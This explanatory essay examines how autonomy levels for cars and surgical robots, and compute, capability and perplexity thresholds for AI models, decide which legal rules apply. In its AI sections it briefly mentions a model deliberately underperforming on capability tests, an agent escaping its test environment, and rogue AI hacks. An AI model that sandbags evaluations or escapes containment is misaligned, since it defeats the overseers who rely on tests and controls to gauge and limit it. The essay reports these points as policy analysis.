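| 5 | The system can drive wherever a typically skilled human could | The robot performs an entire operation with no human |

A car's level of autonomy can change several times in one trip because it depends on which feature is switched on. The same car might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 parking, and be at Level 0 when the driver turns them all off.

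### Where the law uses a level

Many American states attach duties to vehicles designated Level 3, 4 or 5 but not to Level 2 vehicles. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, describes these laws in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. California, for example, wrote those three levels into its definition of an autonomous test vehicle. At the federal level, NHTSA adopted the SAE levels as its standard categories, according to *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by researchers who study how people work with automation. In Europe, Koopman notes, Level 2 systems have their own UN regulation, No. 171, but it differs considerably from the rules for higher levels.

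Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, report that the FDA puts every surgical robot in its middle risk class, regardless of autonomy. That practice goes back to 1993, when the agency cleared a robot for positioning the surgeon's camera. But Yang and colleagues expected some future robots to need premarket approval, and the FDA's discussion paper already ranks AI devices partly by how independently they act. Most of the problems below are therefore still forecasts for surgery, though several have already happened with cars.

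### The manufacturer chooses the level

J3016 states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". SAE International explains that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level, so the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and poor performance doesn't lower it. If the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car falls asleep, the car is still at Level 3, and that person is still officially the one who takes over.

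A law that starts at Level 3 therefore lets a company decide whether the law applies to it. Koopman calls this the Level 2 loophole. A car could cross the United States without human intervention and remain at Level 2, as long as the manufacturer had always intended a human to supervise. Koopman adds that the supervisor might not be in the car. A company could have one remote employee watch ten robotaxis at once, call that supervision, and argue that its fleet was at Level 2.

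Under J3016, it is incorrect to classify a test vehicle as Level 2 just because a safety driver is on board, if the company is developing a Level 4 system. But only the company knows what it is building. To someone on the street, a prototype with a safety driver looks the same as a supervised product, because in both a person sits watching and is supposed to step in.

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without California's testing permit, arguing that they didn't need one because a person supervised each car. The state revoked the cars' registrations within about a week, and Uber took them to Arizona. A determined regulator can evidently reject a company's label for how autonomous its cars are, though that was easier in this case because Uber was openly developing driverless cars.

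Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a harder case, because customers own the cars. The software steers through junctions and responds to traffic lights, but Tesla says the driver must supervise it. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), Koopman calls it the "poster child" for products that do almost everything a robotaxi does while staying at Level 2. In an earlier essay, *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), he accuses the industry of using the loophole to put autonomous test platforms on public roads. That accusation rests mostly on what companies stand to gain, not on evidence of what they intended. A manufacturer may honestly believe that its product needs a supervisor, but the Level 2 label still denies other road users the protection of the stricter law.

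NHTSA can still act on defects in Level 2 cars. In 2023 Tesla recalled more than 360,000 cars in the United States after the agency raised concerns about how Full Self-Driving behaved, including at junctions. By then customers had been using the software on public roads for over two years. Other manufacturers are now introducing similar systems. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz is introducing point-to-point driver assistance in selected California cities in December 2026.

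### A hair-transplant robot outranks one for brain surgery

A level records who does the work, not how much harm a mistake would cause. SAE International acknowledges this in J3016, which describes its levels as names rather than a ranking and warns against reading Level 4 as "better" than Level 3. It also points out that Level 4 vehicles have existed for decades as airport shuttles, which run on a fixed course behind physical barriers. A Level 3 car that can handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is far more difficult to build and could hit far more people.

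Some dangerous functions have no level. J3016 excludes automatic emergency braking because it acts for a moment rather than continuously, but a car that brakes hard for no reason on a motorway can easily cause a crash.

The mismatch is plainer in surgery. Lee and colleagues searched FDA databases for surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023 and assigned a level of autonomy to each of the 49 they found. Only three reached Level 3, including one that harvests hair follicles for transplants. The robots for neurosurgery were all at Level 1, because a surgeon controls their every movement. If duties depended on the level, the hair-transplant robot would face stricter rules than the robots used in brain surgery. Lee and colleagues favour regulation that takes account of autonomy but concede that risk is "ultimately procedure-specific".

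Yang and colleagues had similarly argued in 2017 that a home-help robot and a surgical robot may raise quite different regulatory questions even if both are Level 3. They considered this a bigger problem for medical robots than for self-driving vehicles, because medical robots vary almost without limit in their tasks, settings and risks.

The heart pacemaker is an extreme example. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) puts it at Level 5 "in all but name", because it senses, decides and acts on the patient for years with nobody in the loop. Pacemakers go through premarket approval in the United States because a failure could kill the patient, which was a good reason long before autonomy levels existed.

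### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang died when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, while Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, was steering. Tesla said that Huang knew the system was imperfect and that the crash could have happened only if he was not paying attention. The NTSB later concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane, that Huang had probably been distracted by a game on his phone, and that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were ineffective.

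*Unsafe At Any Level* uses the case to argue that Level 2 itself is badly designed. Engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a process for long without losing concentration. Level 2 gives the driver that job because engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human. The article compares the driver's position to a two-person assignment in which only your teammate has the instructions. You may have to take over without warning and finish the work yourself, and you take all the blame if the team fails.

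Better software can make this worse. Koopman imagines a car that stops at only half of all stop signs. Its driver will not trust it and will keep a foot near the brake. If the car instead stops at 999 signs in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it misses the thousandth. A crash can develop within a few seconds, but a driver whose mind has wandered may need tens of seconds to work out what is happening. So an improvement that prevents many small errors may leave the driver less able to catch a rare serious one, while the car stays at Level 2.

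At Level 3 of J3016, the person no longer has to supervise the driving but must respond when the system asks. They must also notice some obvious mechanical failures, such as a broken suspension part, without being asked. Koopman thinks this can work in narrow conditions. His 2022 essay *What Happens After The Industry's JohnnyCab Adventure?* describes a UN regulation on automated lane keeping that began with slow motorway traffic, allowed the driver about ten seconds to respond, and required the car to do something sensible if nobody did. At higher speeds and on ordinary roads, the car must reliably detect when it cannot handle a situation, and then keep everyone safe until a distracted person is ready.

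Tesla, quoted in *Unsafe At Any Level*, defends its system by saying that attentive drivers who use Autopilot properly are safer than drivers without it. Even if that is true, the system's overall safety also depends on how many drivers stay attentive. In 2022 Koopman found no credible evidence that Level 2 features made cars safer, and noted that NHTSA's crash reports could not show whether they did because companies did not have to report how many miles the systems had driven.

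Surgeons are in a better position than drivers because they are trained professionals working from a plan. But Lee and colleagues observe that today's Level 2 and 3 robots control risk by requiring the surgeon to review and choose what the robot will do, and they doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous robots. Yang and colleagues also warned that as robots take over the manual work, surgeons may lose the dexterity they would need to step in.

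### Three possible levels for one bone-cutting robot

A rule that depends on a system's level of autonomy also depends on people agreeing what that level is, and they don't agree for surgical robots. Lee and colleagues put 42 of their 49 robots (86%) at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2, three (6%) at Level 3 and none at Level 4 or 5. Two years later, Gumbs and colleagues wrote that Level 4 was already routine, and gave laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling as examples.

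The two papers conflict partly because they cover different machines. Lee and colleagues reviewed moderate-risk surgical robots, while the lasers that reshape the cornea are high-risk devices in the United States. Lee and colleagues also left out robotic radiotherapy because it needs no incision, whereas Gumbs and colleagues count it as an example of autonomy.

Both papers cover bone milling, however. Lee and colleagues include the TSolution One, a robot for hip and knee replacements. Its software designs a plan for each patient, and the robot then cuts the bone while the surgeon watches. They rate it Level 3 because the surgeon decides on the plan. Gumbs and colleagues rate the same kind of procedure Level 4 because the machine, rather than the surgeon's hand, removes the bone. Under Yang and colleagues' original wording, a robot that carries out a fixed cutting sequence when a surgeon starts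 it could even count as Level 2. Further testing of the robot would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether the scale measures planning or cutting.

The papers also disagree about the lowest levels of autonomy. Yang and colleagues put remote-controlled surgery at Level 0, while both later papers put it at Level 1. According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015, to stress that the machines it clears have no autonomy and need the surgeon's continuous control. That description fits most of the 49, but not a robot that mills bone while the surgeon looks on.

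Manufacturers add to the confusion by describing their products differently to different audiences. The FDA documents for two of the 49 robots mentioned machine-learning features. Lee and colleagues found three more robots whose makers advertised such features to customers, although the FDA summaries did not mention them. The researchers did not investigate why. A regulator that rated those three robots from the summaries alone would have missed these features.

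### An update can change the level, or hide how much has changed

Regulators approve a product as it is at the time, but software can change it afterward, for example when somebody lets the medication agent write orders. Gumbs and colleagues criticize European law for treating a device as stable after certification.

The FDA requires a new submission for changes to a cleared device. Fifteen of the robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed first reached the market before 2015 and later obtained further clearances for expanded capabilities. But each version has to be equivalent only to its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with, so a series of small changes can produce a robot very different from the original. Researchers call this "predicate creep", and Lee and colleagues cite work that has found it in surgical robotics. A robot could go from steadying the surgeon's hand to planning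 the operation without any reviewer having to compare the last version with the first.

The opposite can happen with cars, which can change enormously while staying at the same level. Tesla sent software for city-street driving to cars that people already owned. Koopman's 2022 essay describes how companies typically add lane changes, then merging, then suburban streets, then left turns across traffic. Each addition gives the driver more to supervise without changing the level. But a company could take a car from Level 2 to Level 4 without changing any code, by announcing that nobody needs to supervise it any more. Under a law that starts at Level 3, that announcement would trigger the stricter duties.

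### What a higher level might cost

Companies have good reason to stay below a threshold. Yang and colleagues report from a survey of manufacturers that bringing a medical device to market cost about $31 million on average through the 510(k) route and about $94 million through premarket approval. The 510(k) route took 10 months and premarket approval took 54.

A trade association for device manufacturers published the survey behind these figures. Yang and colleagues date it to 2014, but the report in their reference list is from 2010, so the figures are old either way. The 10 months run from filing to clearance, while the 54 months run from the company's first contact with the FDA until the device reached the market, so the real difference in time is smaller than it looks. Devices that need premarket approval also tend to be more complicated, so regulation doesn't account for the whole difference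 in cost. Still, a gap of $63 million could influence how a company chooses to describe its robot.

Suppose the FDA required premarket approval only for surgical robots at Level 4 and above on Lee and colleagues' scale. At Level 3, the robot proposes several strategies and the surgeon picks or revises one. At Level 4, the robot selects the best plan and the surgeon approves it. A company could try to keep an otherwise identical robot at Level 3 by having the screen offer three plans with the best one at the top, even though the surgeon would gain very little beyond a list of options. Lee and colleagues raise a different concern, that only the largest companies could afford to cross this threshold, which would leave specialties with small markets further behind.

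### The case for keeping the levels

SAE International can fairly reply that most of this is misuse of J3016. J3016 states that it "imposes no requirements" and that failing to meet the definition of a level does not show that a feature is unsafe. It also states that a full description of a feature needs both its level and its operational design domain. A law that required both would at least distinguish an airport shuttle from a taxi in city traffic.

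Shared terms are useful, too. Before the levels became common, "self-driving" could mean anything from cruise control to a car without a steering wheel, and J3016 now advises against using the word. With its definitions, drivers can learn what the manufacturer expects of them, and engineers and lawyers can discuss the same feature. Gumbs and colleagues want every device in an operating theatre to have a declared level so that somebody can check it. Lee and colleagues think an agreed scale would help regulators decide how much clinical evidence each kind of robot should need. Those decisions are haphazard at present. In their review, all three Level 3 robots had clinical data, but only 13 of the 42 Level 1 robots did.

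SAE International weakens this defence by listing "answering questions of scope" for laws and regulations among the purposes of its levels, which is how legislators have used them. *Unsafe At Any Level* quotes a stronger disclaimer from Tom Sheridan, who originated the idea of levels of automation in 1978. He said he never meant them as "a prescription for designing automation", and gave NHTSA's car categories as an example of levels that did not suit their context.

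The levels are reasonable terms for describing automation, but a poor basis for deciding which legal duties apply. China seems to have kept its levels separate from its legal duties, at least formally. In June 2026 it published its own grading of driving automation as a recommended standard, according to the Chinese outlet 天天值得买 (2026). The safety requirements for autonomous driving systems came in a separate, mandatory standard that August, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

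### Koopman's categories

Koopman would sort cars by what the human has to do. *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021) sets out four categories for finished products and a fifth for prototypes. The table's last column gives Koopman's view of who should be responsible, which may not be the law anywhere.

| Category | Who drives | Who keeps the driving safe | Who is responsible |
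|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Human, with help from the car | Human | The driver, as in an ordinary car |
| Supervised | Car | Human | The driver, unless the car does something no reasonable driver could correct |
| Automated | Car | Car | Not the driver for driving errors, though a person still looks after passengers and cargo |
| Autonomous | Car | Car | No human driver to blame |
| Road testing | Prototype | Trained safety driver | The organisation running the test |

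Koopman's categories improve on J3016 in two ways. They treat prototypes separately, so a company cannot pass one off as a driver aid simply by putting somebody in the seat. They also limit the driver's responsibility for supervision, so the driver is not to blame if the car swerves too suddenly for an ordinary person to react. Koopman places Level 3 under "Supervised", arguing that J3016 still leaves the person to notice some failures unprompted. SAE International says that a Level 3 user need not supervise, so people disagree about how to classify cars as well as robots.

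Unless something observable decides which category applies, the manufacturer would still choose. Koopman proposes checking whether the car can turn at junctions without the driver's input. In 2021 he considered a car that could do so probably a test vehicle, unfit for untrained customers. By 2024 his proposal was more modest. He wanted legislators to define such cars as "Level 2+" and regulate them together with Level 3. J3016 forbids fractional or qualified levels, but the industry already uses the term. An inspector could apply the turning test in an afternoon, without asking anyone about design intent. It would probably cover the new Mercedes system, which can hardly drive from point to point without turning. The test is still crude, since a car that stays on one motorway at high speed can also kill people, and Koopman admits that other criteria are possible.

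### Britain's Act and the UN rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not refer to the SAE levels. It counts a vehicle as self-driving if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The maker's intention still matters, but the government must be satisfied that the vehicle can do what its maker intends. A company must answer for how an authorised vehicle drives. While the self-driving feature is on, a person in the driver's seat is largely immune from prosecution for the car's driving. A service with nobody in that role needs a licensed operator.

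The Act also makes it an offence to market a supervised system in a way likely to convince people that it drives itself. Much of the scheme is not yet working. Gardner (2026), writing for the law firm Shoosmiths, reports that in July 2026 the government had still to produce detailed rules in areas including authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring in use.

Gardner expects Britain to take its technical requirements largely from rules that the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted on 24 June 2026, after about a decade of preparation. The rules consist of a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and a global technical regulation that countries with different systems, such as the United States, can build into their own law.

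Both rest mainly on three duties. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. This system must be audited, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. After release, the manufacturer must monitor how its vehicles perform and report safety problems. Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data, and its driving system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

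This approach deals with several of the faults described above. A safety case concerns a particular system on particular roads, so an airport shuttle and a city taxi would need different arguments even if both were at Level 4. A manufacturer that has to keep reporting cannot rely indefinitely on what its car was like when it was approved. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomes the requirement to explain a system's limits to users, because ordinary people may still misuse a car that can technically drive itself.

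The drafts are vague as a result. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, they depend on these three duties more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that they contain no single bright-line measure of performance. Two approval authorities could read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions. Guidance meant to prevent that was still a draft in the spring. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the agenda for a working-group meeting on 7–11 December 2026 includes both the safety-case provisions and how to assess a "competent and careful" driver.

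The regulation is not yet in force either. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News expected it to do so about a month after adoption. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the American representative said in January 2026 that the United States intended to publish the other text for public comment, which would not make it law.

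Both UN texts cover only systems that can perform the entire driving task, which is effectively the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. Britain's authorisation scheme similarly excludes any car that a person must monitor. In Europe a supervised car must at least meet Regulation 171, but in an American state whose law starts at Level 3, a manufacturer can sell a car that drives its owner from home to the office, based on its own assurance that the owner will be watching the road.

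## What goes wrong when a model's capability or training compute decides which rules apply?

A general-purpose model has no autonomy level, because its developer cannot know whether customers will use it to draft letters or to change prescriptions. Lawmakers have instead ranked these models mainly by the amount of computing used to train them and the size of their developer. The largest AI companies have also written safety policies whose requirements depend on what a model can do.

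### The lines in the laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. By that rule, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just short of the 10²⁶ threshold for a "frontier" model in California, New York and Illinois. That threshold comes from a 2023 federal executive order, since revoked, which used it only to decide which developers had to report to the government.

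The three states add a second test, annual revenue above $500 million, for their heavier duties. The table uses Illinois as the example, based on Cooley's description of its law.

| Rule | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, any frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report before releasing the model |
| Illinois, large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit |
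| EU AI Act | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce its "systemic risks" and secure it |
| Company safety policies | A particular dangerous ability | Apply the safeguards the company has chosen for that ability |

The EU's threshold is lower but more flexible. A model that crosses it is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. The developer can then argue that the model poses no such risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as its test results or number of users. California's law gives no official a similar power over an individual model.

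### The companies' own thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training make a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing the model. The "Critical" level is for models that could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, and it requires safeguards during development too.

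The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "Critical Capability Levels" in similar areas and adds one for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Its early-warning tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks, although Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the level.

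The biggest change of 2026 was the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in February. Earlier versions committed the company not to go past a capability threshold until the matching safeguards were ready, even if that meant stopping. The third version dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and introduced regular public reports on risk. Competition was part of the reason. But Anthropic, which had done the most to promote capability thresholds, also said they had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, and the company's tests could not settle whether they had crossed it.

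### Leading models below the frontier line

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). According to a forum post, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

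Those models are not frontier models under the Illinois definition. Anthropic could release one without the transparency report, though the company-wide duties would still apply if it had trained a larger model. The threshold may still cover the strongest systems. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, to be above the line.

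A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse measure of a model's abilities as training methods improve. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the organisation's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI explains elsewhere that better software also lets developers reach the same score with less computing. Nesov thinks this year's advances could make training three times as efficient. If so, a model that once took 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations to train would take 9 × 10²⁵, and the state laws would no longer cover it even though its abilities were unchanged.

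The speed-up that Epoch AI found roughly coincides with the spread of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and gets a reward for succeeding. California's law counts operations at this stage the same as earlier ones, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more ability than one used to train on another web page.

The total may also leave out two other sources of ability. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model picks up some of the large model's skill, but its compute total looks low unless the law also counts the compute used to train the large model. A finished model can also do better by working on a problem for longer. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Chinese-led international body, names computing at the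 time of use as one reason recent models have improved. A customer who lets a model work for six hours instead of six minutes has, in a sense, a more capable system without any further training.

A compute threshold misses some dangerous models, and it can also cover harmless ones, because computing gets cheaper and more firms can afford it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised the second problem in October 2026 about a federal bill that Sacks said Anthropic had written. The bill set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks as predicting that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) says that a broad definition burdens fairly benign models and a narrow one misses dangerous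 ones, but a legislature that relies on a single number can easily make both errors at once.

The revenue test protects small businesses well from the cost of the heavier duties, but it has little to do with danger. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors and sells nothing is "small" under these laws, even if it trains one of the largest models in the world.

California anticipated some of this, so its law, SB 53, has the state's Department of Technology review the definitions every year and recommend changes. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, lists which companies to cover among the choices the state still faces as it puts the law into practice. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed amount of compute. That definition will not go out of date, but developers cannot tell from it in advance whether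 they are covered.

### Who decides that a model has crossed?

A threshold based on capability should, in principle, track danger more closely than one based on training compute. Someone still has to decide which capability matters, choose a test for it and judge the result, and at present the developer usually does all three. The car levels have much the same weakness. According to Cooley, Illinois law requires large developers to define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and assess their models against them. A company that sets its threshold too high and applies it faithfully could well pass its audit.

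The tests can also make a model look less capable than it is, so a low score is weaker evidence of its abilities than a high score. An outside tester may have a few days with a model that refuses dangerous requests, whereas users will have months to find a way around the refusals and may connect the model to better tools. A model might also do badly on purpose if it has learned what a high score would lead to.

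In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI responded cautiously to this uncertainty. In May Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 its stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons, although it had not confirmed this. OpenAI did much the same in July for its ChatGPT agent, where the concern was biology. Caution is right when the possible harm is mass death. But the threshold then no longer decides by itself which protections apply, because the company has to judge how much doubt justifies the stricter ones.

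A numerical pass mark can quickly become outdated, even though it looks more objective. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 by 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. A law written in 2020 to cover models scoring over 95% would have sounded strict but would never have applied to any model.

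### Capability is only part of the risk

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations but requires less of developers. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI's AI. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called this a mistake. OpenAI's revenue is far above the $500 million threshold for the law's strictest tier, so a company can evidently be in that tier without the law covering what its models do.

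Newsom's objection was sound, even though he later accepted the same threshold. The hospital's medication agent could run on a modest model that falls below every threshold in the table and still give a patient a fatal dose. A much more capable model, used only to summarise published research, might never be able to hurt anybody. Capability alone is a weaker guide to risk than it seems, because risk also depends on what the system has permission to do, who can access it, and what will stop it when it goes wrong.

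A model's abilities don't all change together, either. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Leaving out some of the text would hardly change the amount of compute, so both versions would face the same rules under a compute threshold. An index that averages hundreds of tests would barely change either. A developer can therefore make a model somewhat safer in one respect and still face the same rules.

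But the effect was limited. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so even the restricted version was far better at hacking than its predecessor, probably because much of hacking is ordinary skill with software. Moonshot also published the model's weights in November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone with the hardware can now train it further and try to restore the missing knowledge. The same 81% would be less worrying in a model kept on its developer's servers, where the developer could watch for misuse and close accounts.

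### A limit measured by perplexity

A newer proposal would use a series of thresholds to decide when companies must stop. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the laboratories would agree on the thresholds, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and the first would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

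Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say that OpenAI lost ground to competitors when it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment. But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and, before seeing each token, gives a probability to every possible next one. The score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came. For a passage of N tokens, perplexity is

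(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ to the second, and so on.

Two models predict the same passage of four tokens. Model A gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/256. Its perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. Model B gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/64, so its perplexity is about 2.8 and it is the better predictor. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call pretraining loss. In base 2, the loss is 2 bits per token for Model A and 1.5 for Model B.

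A week before the proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most methods in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, so prediction quality is what to track. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that pretraining loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many tests have become obsolete. Pretraining loss has not yet levelled off the way scores on those tests have.

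### Kaplan's reply

Four days after Altman and Brockman's proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss figures and a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but opposes a limit based on loss alone, because developers measure loss before reinforcement learning and much of a model's usable ability now comes from that later stage.

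Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The table gives the figures Faisal reports, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

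These scores need some caution. According to *Epoch AI*, a page in an online collection of notes on the field, Anthropic's index rests mostly on the company's internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Anthropic is in effect using its own measure to criticise a competitor's. But the history of OpenAI's models supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads Pachocki's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, though hardly anybody who used both would call them similar.

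A limit on loss might also change what companies do. Kaplan expects it to push them towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Lorica points to a related worry of Anthropic's, that companies would use the time under the limit to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the resulting stock of unused methods an overhang. If the limit loosened, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the limit. Anyone who stole the methods could use them immediately.

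The measure is also open to cheating. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, which would make its perplexity infinite. Even a very low probability can have a large effect. If Model B gave the last of its four tokens a probability of about one in a million instead of 1/4, its perplexity would rise from 2.8 to 64, though its other predictions would be unchanged. Auditors would notice something that crude, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed how it splits text into tokens, or trained for a slightly different goal, and had a respectable technical reason for doing so.

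Comparing companies is difficult for similar reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different data and in different units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves. This problem looks solvable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared set of texts. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* already compares 19 models with public weights this way, using text published after their training and correcting for differences in how they divide it into tokens.

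Ivanov used the results to estimate how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So even a perfectly enforced limit might only halve the speed of progress, with a plausible range of about a third to three quarters of the old speed. The estimate may overstate the slowdown, because it comes from a period when developers were free to improve both stages of training. Under a limit, they would put all their effort into the stage that was still unrestricted.

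Larsen and colleagues accept nearly all of these objections but still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party enforces it. They argue that a partial slowdown would provide more time, and that extending an imperfect standard is easier than creating one from nothing. Kaplan would rather start with several measures. According to Faisal, these are a score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies to check the figures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much AI is speeding up AI research, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

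Kaplan's list is closer to what people fear, but it is much harder to write into an agreement. A score of 149 is higher than 127, but nobody can say what becomes dangerous at 150, and two companies could argue for months about how much faster AI has made their research. Pachocki has the same difficulty, and acknowledges that perplexity isn't tied to any test a company could act on. Both would need other evidence to decide where to set the limit.

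### What a crude threshold is good for

One advantage of compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate the number of operations in a training run before starting it, whereas it learns what the model can do only afterwards. The calculation costs almost nothing, and two officials working separately should get the same answer, which nobody can promise for a safety case. Outsiders can also check the figure to some extent, because a very large run needs many chips and a lot of electricity. That last advantage is weakening. As backslashN points out, Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller ones may now be enough to train a dangerous model.

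A compute threshold also exempts most firms. A startup that adapts another company's model for dentists can tell from a limit of 10²⁶ operations that the rules don't apply to it, without hiring a lawyer to assess its "catastrophic risk".

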